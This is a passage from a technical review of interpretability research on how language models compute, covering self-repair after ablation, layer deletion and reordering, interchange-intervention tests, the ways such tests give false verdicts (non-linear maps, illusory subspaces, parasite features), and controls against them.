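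One reason a network can partly compensate for an ablated head is normalization. Before scoring the possible tokens, the network divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the scores. In many layers, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although the researchers treat the figure as a rough indication.

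Another cause of self-repair is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is then 0.7, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often had large effects of this kind, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

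The amount of self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one attention head while a model trained further on the task with two names. Self-repair for that head increased steadily until an abrupt change later in training.

### Backup or counterweight?

When a researcher removes a component completely, a backup that switches on after a failure can look the same as a mechanism that always counteracts the component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguished the two by weakening a signal in stages. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claimed fact.

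In each model, one or two neurons had an unusually large influence. Setting these core neurons to their values for the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. In Llama 3 8B, a single neuron had this effect. Because nearly half the preference remained, describing the verdict as a single variable would leave out too much, but describing it as the sum of thousands of equal contributions would miss the large influence of the core neurons.

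The researchers then varied the core signal, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for its normal value, −1 for its value on the opposite statement and 0 for the point halfway between. They measured how much each later component supported the right verdict. This support, $E$, approximately followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the core in the intact model, and does so less as the core signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half-doses, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that responded only to a failure would instead contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, then contribute more.

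Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the two-names task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much of what looked like a response to damage was already happening in the intact network. But the main experiment used only one kind of question, and its components were selected because they raise or lower the scores of words related to truth. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's tests, so the relative importance of each cause may depend on the task and the intervention.

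Other evidence of correction comes from networks running normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

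When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposing output changed almost in proportion. The next layer canceled some parts of the contribution almost entirely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this explanation. Their findings are still a problem for the assumption that an intermediate result is complete before it is used. Information present after one layer may be gone after the next, which is another reason not to treat an early reading as a settled value.

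### Skipping and reordering whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi families. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the outermost layers were changed. If every layer performed a necessary step in a fixed order, either change should have ruined the answer. Models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of these layers' operations can happen in either order.

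Disturbing the first layer, however, was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also reported that deleting the first layer badly damaged performance, while deleting any other had almost no visible effect. Lad and colleagues think the first layer works as an extension of the embedding. They explain the robustness of the other layers by comparing the network to a group of smaller networks that vote on the output, so losing one vote rarely changes the result.

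In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Llama 2 7B. They skipped a block of middle layers, reversed or shuffled their order, or gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs. Performance declined gradually as they enlarged the block. Shuffling the layers did less damage than skipping them, so the layers were still useful out of order.

The middle layers do differ from one another, however. Replacing all the layers in a block with copies of the center layer soon reduced performance to chance. This was the most harmful change tested, and much worse than leaving the layers out.

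Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where performance fell sharply. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations for the cost of three sets of clothes but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 and 3 × $42 as $142. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers than tasks that rely mainly on meaning do.

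Part of this difference may come from the length of the answers. A model solves GSM8K problems by writing out several calculations, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a change left each token 98% reliable, a solution of 50 tokens would be entirely correct only 36% of the time. Length is a less likely explanation for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which was also among the most sensitive benchmarks. The result is consistent with the flat depth scores for harder mathematics problems, because a task can depend heavily on the order of the layers without using more of them as it gets harder.

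### Why redundancy is not evidence of graded computation

Surviving an ablation shows that the network can produce the answer without the part that is missing. It does not show whether the values inside the network are discrete or graded. Four ways of computing 8 + 6 illustrate the difference:

| How the network computes P | Values | Result after losing one part |
|---|---|---|
| One layer writes 14 | Discrete | The sum is lost |
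| Three places each hold 14, and the majority decides | Discrete | 14 |
| Three layers bring the estimate to 9, 12 and then 14 by adding fixed amounts | Graded | 12, if the last layer is missing |
| Six layers start from 0, and each halves the remaining distance to 14 | Graded | 13.56, which rounds to 14 |

The system with three copies survives even though all its values are whole numbers, while the system that adds fixed amounts fails even though it computes P gradually. In the last system, any one layer can be missing and the layers can run in any order, because they all do the same thing. A test that counts only correct answers would not distinguish this system from the one with three copies.

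Researchers can learn more by removing more parts and measuring the scores as well as the top answer. If the parts decide the answer by majority vote, the first removal may leave the top answer unchanged, just as the first swap may. If each layer instead halves the remaining distance, every removal makes the estimate worse, from 13.78 with all six layers to 13.56 with five and 13.13 with four. But a steady decline isn't decisive, because a set of yes-or-no heuristics would also produce one. Removing each heuristic reduces support for the correct answer, even if no variable in the network ever had an intermediate value.

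## Can the tests give the wrong verdict?

An interchange intervention can support a step that a network never performs, or miss one that it does perform. The first error occurs with the adding system described earlier, which has thirty yes-or-no units, ten for each number. The system adds all three numbers at once by counting how many units are on, and never computes X + Y.

The network still passes a DAS test for X + Y. The test needs only one direction, which gives equal weight to the twenty units for X and Y. With the base 2+3+4 and the source 8+6+1, the swap raises each of these units by 9/20, so the output rises by 9, from 9 to the predicted 18. The same happens for every other pair, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. A test for a bypass also finds none.

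The test correctly predicts how the output responds to changes in the twenty units, but it gives no evidence that the system adds X and Y first, because directions for Y + Z and X + Z also score 1. The swap also leaves units at values such as 0.45 and 1.45, which no ordinary input produces.

### Maps that can do the task themselves

DAS looks for a variable by rotating the network's internal state. The definition of causal abstraction also allows other alignment maps, provided they are reversible. Suppose a map $\phi$ turns the state into new coordinates, some for P and the rest for everything else. A swap replaces the coordinates for P and converts the result back:

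$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_P(h_s),\; \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_b)\big) .$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. Some map then makes every swap between real inputs succeed. The theorem has five conditions:

| Condition | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
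| The possible inputs are countable | True of text |
| Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer | Almost certain in a transformer with random weights, if it computes with exact real numbers |
| At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's variables | Likely for a large network and a short algorithm |
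| The network solves the task | True of most networks that researchers study |

The three-number sum shows how such a map can exist. Since every input has its own internal state, the state for 2+3+4 identifies all three numbers. The map can compute that P is 5, put 5 in one coordinate and keep a record of the input in the others. After the swap, the coordinates contain 14 and the record of 2+3+4. No input produces this combination, so the map can do the addition itself and convert the combination into any state that makes the network output 18, regardless of how the network computes sums.

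A map of this kind could also make a graded or parallel computation look like a discrete step. Suppose a network's estimate of P is 13.8 for one input and 14.1 for another. A non-linear map can split these into a whole number and a remainder, (14, −0.2) and (14, 0.1), and swap only the whole number. P would then appear discrete, although the network never rounds it. If the network instead has separate neurons for the size of P and its last digit, the map can combine them into 14, swap that number, and set all the neurons to match the new one, which would make P look like one variable in one place.

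In practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, with its two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the two intermediate results fell substantially in the network's third layer, which a researcher could take as a sign that the network had finished using those results. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA above 0.80 even in networks with random weights.

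They also tested Pythia language models on the two-names task, using an algorithm whose only variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached an IIA of 1 in models of every size before any training. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't solve the task, so the problem also occurs outside the theorem's conditions. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

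The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a search may not find it. For an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, IIA stayed near 0.50 with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map as an extreme form of overfitting. Their learned maps worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when those sentences used names that were not in the training data.

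The remaining problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in another form, while one who allows any map can confirm almost any hypothesis. Earlier researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. They never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

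### Two directions that only work together

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 .$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always 0. Suppose a researcher swaps along the direction halfway between these two units, with $x = 1$ in the base and $x = 5$ in the source. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has the same effect as replacing $h_3$, although neither unit it changes normally carries the signal.

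Makelov and colleagues argue that this situation is common inside MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. They looked for a variable for the order of the names in the two-names task, searching both an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and the residual stream. To check each direction, they removed its disconnected part and repeated the swap:

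| What they swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the correct name | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

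A fall of 100% removes the preference, and a larger fall reverses it. The direction in the MLP had a considerable effect even though replacing the whole MLP did not reduce the preference. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that a network's states naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may partly lie in those directions. They apply the check to $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the correct answer.

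This calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with vectors of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. But the illusory direction leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it passes too. In the three-unit network, the check can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction play the role of $h_3$. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

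Wu and colleagues also object that a direction that changes 4.2% of answers is a failed search, not an illusion. If a model's probability for the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model would lose about half its preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components that each removed half the preference would reliably change the answer. Both points are reasonable and support reporting the scores as well as IIA.

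The reply's criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Almost any model contains a direction that changes one answer to another, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, accept that using a direction the network ignores is not a defect in itself. They object to alignment maps that join two directions the network uses for unrelated purposes or doesn't use together. A discriminating direction separates inputs according to some property. Moving the network's state along a steering direction changes the output. If a map uses a discriminating direction to drive a steering direction that the network doesn't connect to it, the map creates what they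 call a parasite feature, an apparent variable that passes the intervention test.

Their example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a woman takes a plural verb, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". Suppose a competent model stores gender in one coordinate (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and grammatical number in another (negative for "is", positive for "are"). Its state is (−1, −1) for the sentence about the man and (1, −1) for the one about the woman, so it correctly continues both with "is".

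An invertible linear map can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$. Swapping one coordinate then gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1 .$$

Suppose $r = (1, 0)$, which reads gender, and $w = (1, 1.5)$, which also changes number. Swapping the value from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1.5) = (1, 2), and the model now outputs "are". The researcher seems to have found a variable through which gender determines the verb.

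A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which makes it less likely to give the wrong verdict but doesn't rule it out. If that direction lies halfway between gender and number, the swap gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between "is" and "are". But if the model stores gender as −3 and 3 instead, the same rotation gives (0, 2), and the false rule works again.

*Parasite Features* proves when a suitable linear map exists. Let $m$ be how far the swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminating direction. The map works if some value of $m$ satisfies

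$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \;<\; m \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} .$$

The lower limit ensures that a swap between the two classes changes the output. It is small when the distance between the classes, at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$, is large compared with the greatest distance the state may have to travel along the steering direction. The upper limit prevents swaps within a class from changing the output. It is large when the members of each class lie close together ($\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$) and every state is far from the threshold ($\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$). The directions must also not be parallel, but these conditions don't require the network to connect them.

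The researchers tested this with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the state, then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this flexible map reproduced the false agreement rule more consistently across layers than a rotation did. In Qwen2 1.5B, the flexible map's best swaps multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation alone multiplied the odds by about 13, slightly more than the flexible map did. The researchers don't know whether the rotation had found a parasite feature in that model.

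The false agreement rule is harmless because nobody would propose it. The second task tests a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B carries a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers, as people do on paper. For 27 + 64, the units make 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the more flexible map could, on problems that were not in its training data.

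Several checks suggest that this success was spurious. When the researchers trained the map to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, every number from 1 to 9 worked in at least 96.6% of cases, so the search could have succeeded whether or not Llama uses the carry to add 10. Removing the two directions reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama doesn't need these directions.

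The researchers also moved the state to many points in the plane of the two directions and recorded the output. For the carry, one diagonal of the plane separated the inputs, and the other changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. This check is useful, but the definition of a parasite feature still depends on an informal judgment that two directions are causally independent. The check also doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since the network could store one in another form.

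This kind of error could make a parallel computation look sequential. Llama could compute the tens digit in parallel with the units digit, and its internal state could still contain information about whether the units add up to 10 or more. A test that combined that information with a direction that changes the answer by 10 would make it appear that Llama adds the units first and then carries, as people do on paper.

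### When a real step scores low

A low IIA can also mislead, most simply when the researcher tests the wrong place. In their reply, Wu and colleagues looked for the variable for the order of the names in GPT-2 small. In their test, a swap that has no effect scores 0. At the last token, IIA was 0.11 just before layer 8 and 0.69 just after it. At earlier tokens it was close to 0. A researcher who searched only those tokens, or only the early layers, would have missed the variable.

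The attention heads in layer 8 each scored 0 when tested one at a time. The two most important heads together scored less than 0.20, while the attention layer's combined output scored 0.48. Each head contributes part of the signal, but not enough to change the answer on its own. If swapping several parts together restores the predicted effect, the variable exists and the researcher had tested too few parts at once.

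The search may also use too few directions. For example, a network might represent months as points on a circle, with March at (0, 1) and September at (0, −1). Swapping only the first coordinate from September into March changes nothing, because both have 0 there. Swapping both coordinates changes March to September. Researchers can increase the number of directions until IIA stops rising. They should repeat this in an untrained network, because extra directions also make it easier to fit a false algorithm.

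Some variables have no linear code. Suppose two units are each 1 or −1. The first unit's sign represents variable A, and variable B is true when the two signs agree. Replacing both units' values with those from another input transfers A as well as B, and no rotation can isolate B. A non-linear map can separate them by using the first unit and the product of the two as coordinates. If such a map succeeds where rotations fail, the network may have a non-linear variable, or the map may have computed the variable itself. If the variable is in the network, the same map should fail on an untrained network and succeed on kinds of input absent from the map's training.

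A swap can also fail because it creates a state that the network never enters. Suppose a network computes P = X + Y and stores it in twenty units, with five of them on when P is 5. Changing P from 5 to 14 with a swap along the direction that counts these units raises each unit by 0.45. If the next layer treats a unit as on only above 0.5, it still treats the fifteen units that were off as off, and the network still answers 9. Swapping the values of all twenty units gives the correct answer, 18.

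Such states are harmless if they differ only in directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* cites work by Grant and colleagues that distinguishes these cases from harmful ones, in which the swap activates pathways that are normally inactive. Researchers can measure how far a swapped state lies from the states that ordinary inputs produce. If failures are concentrated among the most distant states, the intervention probably caused them. It also helps to use inputs that differ in little besides the tested variable. To test a carry, for example, researchers can pair 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, which has the same tens digits but no carry.

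Finally, the algorithm may have the right form but the wrong variable. In one case, researchers tested whether a position in GPT-2 small held the value of "(a and b) or c", but it seemed to hold only c. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) choose inputs that prevent this kind of confusion. For multiple-choice questions, they propose that a model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter.

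Suppose the base question has options A to D with the fourth correct, and the source question has options labeled Q, M, T and K with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer M. If a swap meant to move the position consistently gives M, the swapped location holds the letter. An unfinished step would instead tend to produce intermediate answers or divided probabilities.

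### A sequence of controls

Researchers can guard against both errors by starting with the least flexible map and choosing in advance which layers and positions, and how many directions, to test. If a rotation fails, they can try a more flexible map, but the controls matter more as the map becomes more flexible.

The first control is to run the same search on a network with random weights, and on one with the same design that can't do the task. The meaningful score is the difference between the trained network's score and theirs. This control would have revealed the problem with the non-linear maps that scored 1 in untrained Pythia models. It is also useful for less flexible methods, such as the boundless DAS search in the Alpaca study.

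The second is to test inputs that differ meaningfully from the training examples. New names exposed the non-linear maps, but new sentences with familiar names did not. Even new words may not be enough to detect a parasite feature. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map learned to make Llama's judgment of a review depend on whether it was about food or entertainment, instead of on adjectives such as "wonderful" and "awful". With nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training examples, the swaps still multiplied the odds of the predicted judgment by about 37. The property that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the output can both generalize, even if the network never connects them.

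For this reason, the third control is to test rival algorithms with the same number of variables and the same range of values. Some should be plausible, such as adding Y and Z first. Others should be algorithms the network almost certainly doesn't use, such as a carry that adds 7. If all of them succeed, a high score for the preferred algorithm is little evidence that the network uses it. In the system with thirty units, this control would show that X + Y has no advantage over the other two partial sums. A difference between rivals' scores is also more informative than a low score for a single algorithm, because weaknesses in the method may affect all the scores.

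Next, the researcher can examine how the network uses the proposed variable when nothing is swapped. Removing the variable's directions should damage performance, though self-repair may reduce the damage, and the states for different values should already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. If swapping one direction inside a component has a large effect but swapping the whole component has almost none, the cause may be a dormant direction or two real effects that normally cancel.

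The most demanding control is to test the method on a network whose algorithm the researcher already knows. For the three-number sum, the researcher could build one network that completes X + Y before adding Z, and another that adds all three numbers at once. If the method can't tell these two networks apart, it can't establish which design GPT-2 small uses.

Mueller and colleagues evaluated methods for finding circuits, the connections that matter for a task, in a similar way. They trained a model to use a known circuit for the two-names task, then measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 out of 1, and a random ranking scored 0.44. Testing every connection separately with an exact intervention scored only 0.28, although it did best on GPT-2 small by a different measure. The researchers may have used too few examples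 for this slow method, and separate tests can miss connections that matter only in combination.

### How well current methods locate variables

A second part of the benchmark compares methods for finding a particular variable. For each task, Mueller and colleagues wrote a causal model and tested interventions on inputs that the language model answered correctly. DAS generally did best, which they expected because it is the only method in the comparison that uses the causal model to learn its directions. These are its IIA values on average and at the best layer:

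| Variable | Gemma 2 2B, average | Gemma 2 2B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, simple questions | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Letter of the correct option, simple questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Position of the correct option, science questions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Letter of the correct option, science questions | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
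| Continent of a city | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Country of a city | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Language of a city | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The letter scores are weak evidence about intermediate steps, because the letter is the model's output. Replacing the whole internal vector at the best layer also scored 1.00 for the letter in both models. The position is a better test because it is supposed to come before the answer. On the simple questions, replacing the whole vector scored at most 0.77 for the position in Gemma and 0.68 in Llama, well below the DAS scores. This is good evidence that the models represent the position separately from the letter. The gaps between the average and best scores also show how much a result can depend on the choice of layer.

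Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary coordinates of the internal vector, so researchers who use those features to look for a known variable may miss one that DAS can locate.

The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. Gemma scored at chance, and Llama showed only faint signs of success. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. The first possibility fits the evidence that language models add in parallel.

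Nobody knows which variables these models contain, so a low score on the benchmark could mean either a poor method or a wrong hypothesis. A higher score wouldn't settle the question either. Mueller and colleagues wrote that beating their results on the carry would require genuine progress, but the flexible linear map in *Parasite Features* later beat those results using directions that don't seem necessary for Llama's addition.

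## What can replace a fixed sequence of discrete steps?

When a step-by-step algorithm fails its tests, a researcher can divide the inputs among several algorithms, change the algorithm's variables, accept it as an approximation, or derive a new hypothesis from the network itself. Each option has a cost:

| Option | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use several algorithms, each for some of the inputs | Describes networks that treat inputs differently | Can fit the data without describing the network |
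| Change the variables | Can describe graded and parallel computation | More variables to find and understand, or less detail |
| Accept an approximation | Keeps a short, readable algorithm | Someone must decide which errors matter |
| Start from the network's own parts | Needs no algorithm in advance | Produces many parts that people must still group and interpret |

### A different algorithm for each group of inputs

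Pîslar and colleagues developed combined causal models to describe the middle layers of GPT-2 small, where no single algorithm fit the three-number sum except the trivial model. A combined model divides the possible inputs into regions and uses a different algorithm in each. In their illustration, the region depends on the size of X:

$$O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } X \le 3 \\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < X \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X > 6 \end{cases}$$

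Here $P_{XY}$ is X + Y, $P_{YZ}$ is Y + Z, and $P_{XYZ}$ is the total. On any input, only the variable for that input's region has a value.

A combined model is rated on strength and faithfulness. Strength is the share of inputs that it assigns to something other than the trivial model. Faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) within the regions. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Assigning every input to X + Y gives full strength, but faithfulness may be low.

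To find the regions, the researchers test every pair of inputs under every algorithm, swapping in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. They then set a minimum faithfulness, such as 0.9. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by their scores with the others and add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's average score stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs. Any inputs that no algorithm can cover are assigned to the trivial model. Because this greedy search never reconsiders an earlier choice, it can miss a better division.

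Pîslar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on logical formulas such as "not ((not true) and false)". Each formula has two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and three places where a "not" may appear, which gives 64 formulas. One can evaluate a formula from the inside out, or first move the outer "not" inward, since "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)". In layer 10, a combination of two algorithms covered 88% of the inputs at full faithfulness, while single algorithms covered less than 50%. In this combination, one algorithm's variable was the operator in front of the first truth value, and the other's was that truth value after its own operator and the outer one had acted on it. When the minimum faithfulness was lowered to 0.8, single algorithms covered every input.

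The 88% figure is only a modest improvement on 75%, which two algorithms can reach using a part of the network that does nothing. A swap that has no effect on the output still matches the prediction whenever base and source have the same value of the variable. Half of the 64 formulas have a "not" in front of the first truth value, so that half forms a region with perfect faithfulness. A second algorithm can cover half of the remaining formulas in the same way, which brings the total to 48. The combination that reached 88% covers only about eight more, and another combination in the paper reached exactly 75%.

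Accidental success of this kind is rarer in the addition task, where at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs share a value of X + Y. But a combined model can still misdescribe a graded computation. In the earlier example of gradual mixing, inputs with small values of Z formed one group and inputs with large values formed another, each with an IIA of 1, although every input was in the same state. A combined model that used X + Y for one group and Z for the other would have perfect strength and faithfulness, but it would wrongly imply that the network holds different quantities for the two groups.

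Fitting the regions to the data can make a hypothesis too easy to satisfy. With seven algorithms and 1,000 inputs, there are $7^{1000}$ ways to assign an algorithm to each input. Pîslar and colleagues chose and scored the regions on the same interventions, and they report no test on inputs left out of the fitting. The procedure also ignores swaps between regions, which make up half of all input pairs when there are two regions of equal size.

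A stricter version would describe each region by a rule, such as "X is at most 3", instead of a list of inputs, which makes no prediction about inputs that aren't on it. It would then test the rule on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

### Changing the variables

A researcher can also keep a single causal model but give it continuous values, a separate estimate of P for each layer, or many variables that affect the output at once, such as the positions on Llama's six circles. Researchers can test such models with the same interventions, but they must align every variable with the network, which gives a flexible search more chances to find a match by accident. A model with thousands of yes-or-no rules may also be accurate but not much easier to understand than the network.

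The variables can also be coarser or finer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) borrows the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. The right variable is whether the target is red. Similarly, if a network's later layers respond only to whether a price is above a limit, a variable for the exact difference between the two has too much detail.

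But coarser variables can remove the part of the computation that a researcher wanted to explain. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, a procedure that repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. If we ignore the individual comparisons, the model has one variable for each position in the list after each pass. If we merge the passes and keep only the final values, the model only turns an unsorted list into a sorted one, as every correct sorting procedure does. A description of only layers 4 and 11 of GPT-2 small would likewise leave out how the network adds.

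### How wrong may an algorithm be?

Instead of changing the algorithm, a researcher can specify how much error to accept. Exact causal abstraction requires interventions to have the same results in the network and the algorithm. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow the results to differ by up to a distance $\alpha$. In the notation used earlier, the condition is

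$$\max_{i,\,x}\; d\Big(\tau\big(N_i(x)\big),\; A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)\Big) \le \alpha .$$

The maximum covers every allowed intervention $i$ and every input $x$, so this guarantee covers the worst case. When $\alpha$ is 0, the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average the distance over inputs, or that measure how often it exceeds a chosen limit. They leave the distance function $d$ to the researcher, who may give no weight to a variable that doesn't matter for their purpose.

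Geiger and colleagues generalize this further by letting the researcher choose a measure of similarity, a probability for each intervention, a statistic to summarize the results, and a cutoff. IIA is the special case where an intervention scores 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

These choices can make the same algorithm look good or bad. Geiger and colleagues give the example of approximating addition with an algorithm that handles only multiples of 10. If it rounds every number down, it turns 27 + 64 into 20 + 60 = 80, while the true sum, 91, rounds down to 90. The algorithm is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Its largest error is 10, its average error is 4.5, and its accuracy is 55%.

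The way an intervention sets a variable also matters. Beckers and colleagues point out that one could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. We would then learn little from a thermometer about how the room normally behaves. Their approach lets the researcher specify how likely each way of setting the variable is. An interchange intervention has a similar problem, because it can give P the value 14 through an internal state that no ordinary input produces.

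### Attribution graphs

With other methods, researchers start with the network's parts and look for an algorithm afterwards. An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced which others while a model processed one prompt. Researchers used such a graph to find the two routes from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to supply the features that replace the model's MLPs. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The researchers then run a prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at the values they took. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a version with a separate transcoder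 for each layer, this makes the model linear around that prompt. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it writes, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J$ is the combined effect of the frozen layers between them. Researchers delete the smallest contributions to make the graph readable. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

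People don't have to write an algorithm in advance, but they still do much of the work of turning the graph into one. In the vision-language study, human experts derived the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the work of grouping features and labeling the groups. Grouping can reintroduce the assumption of discrete steps, because a person who groups many graded features under the label "Texas" has created a single discrete step.

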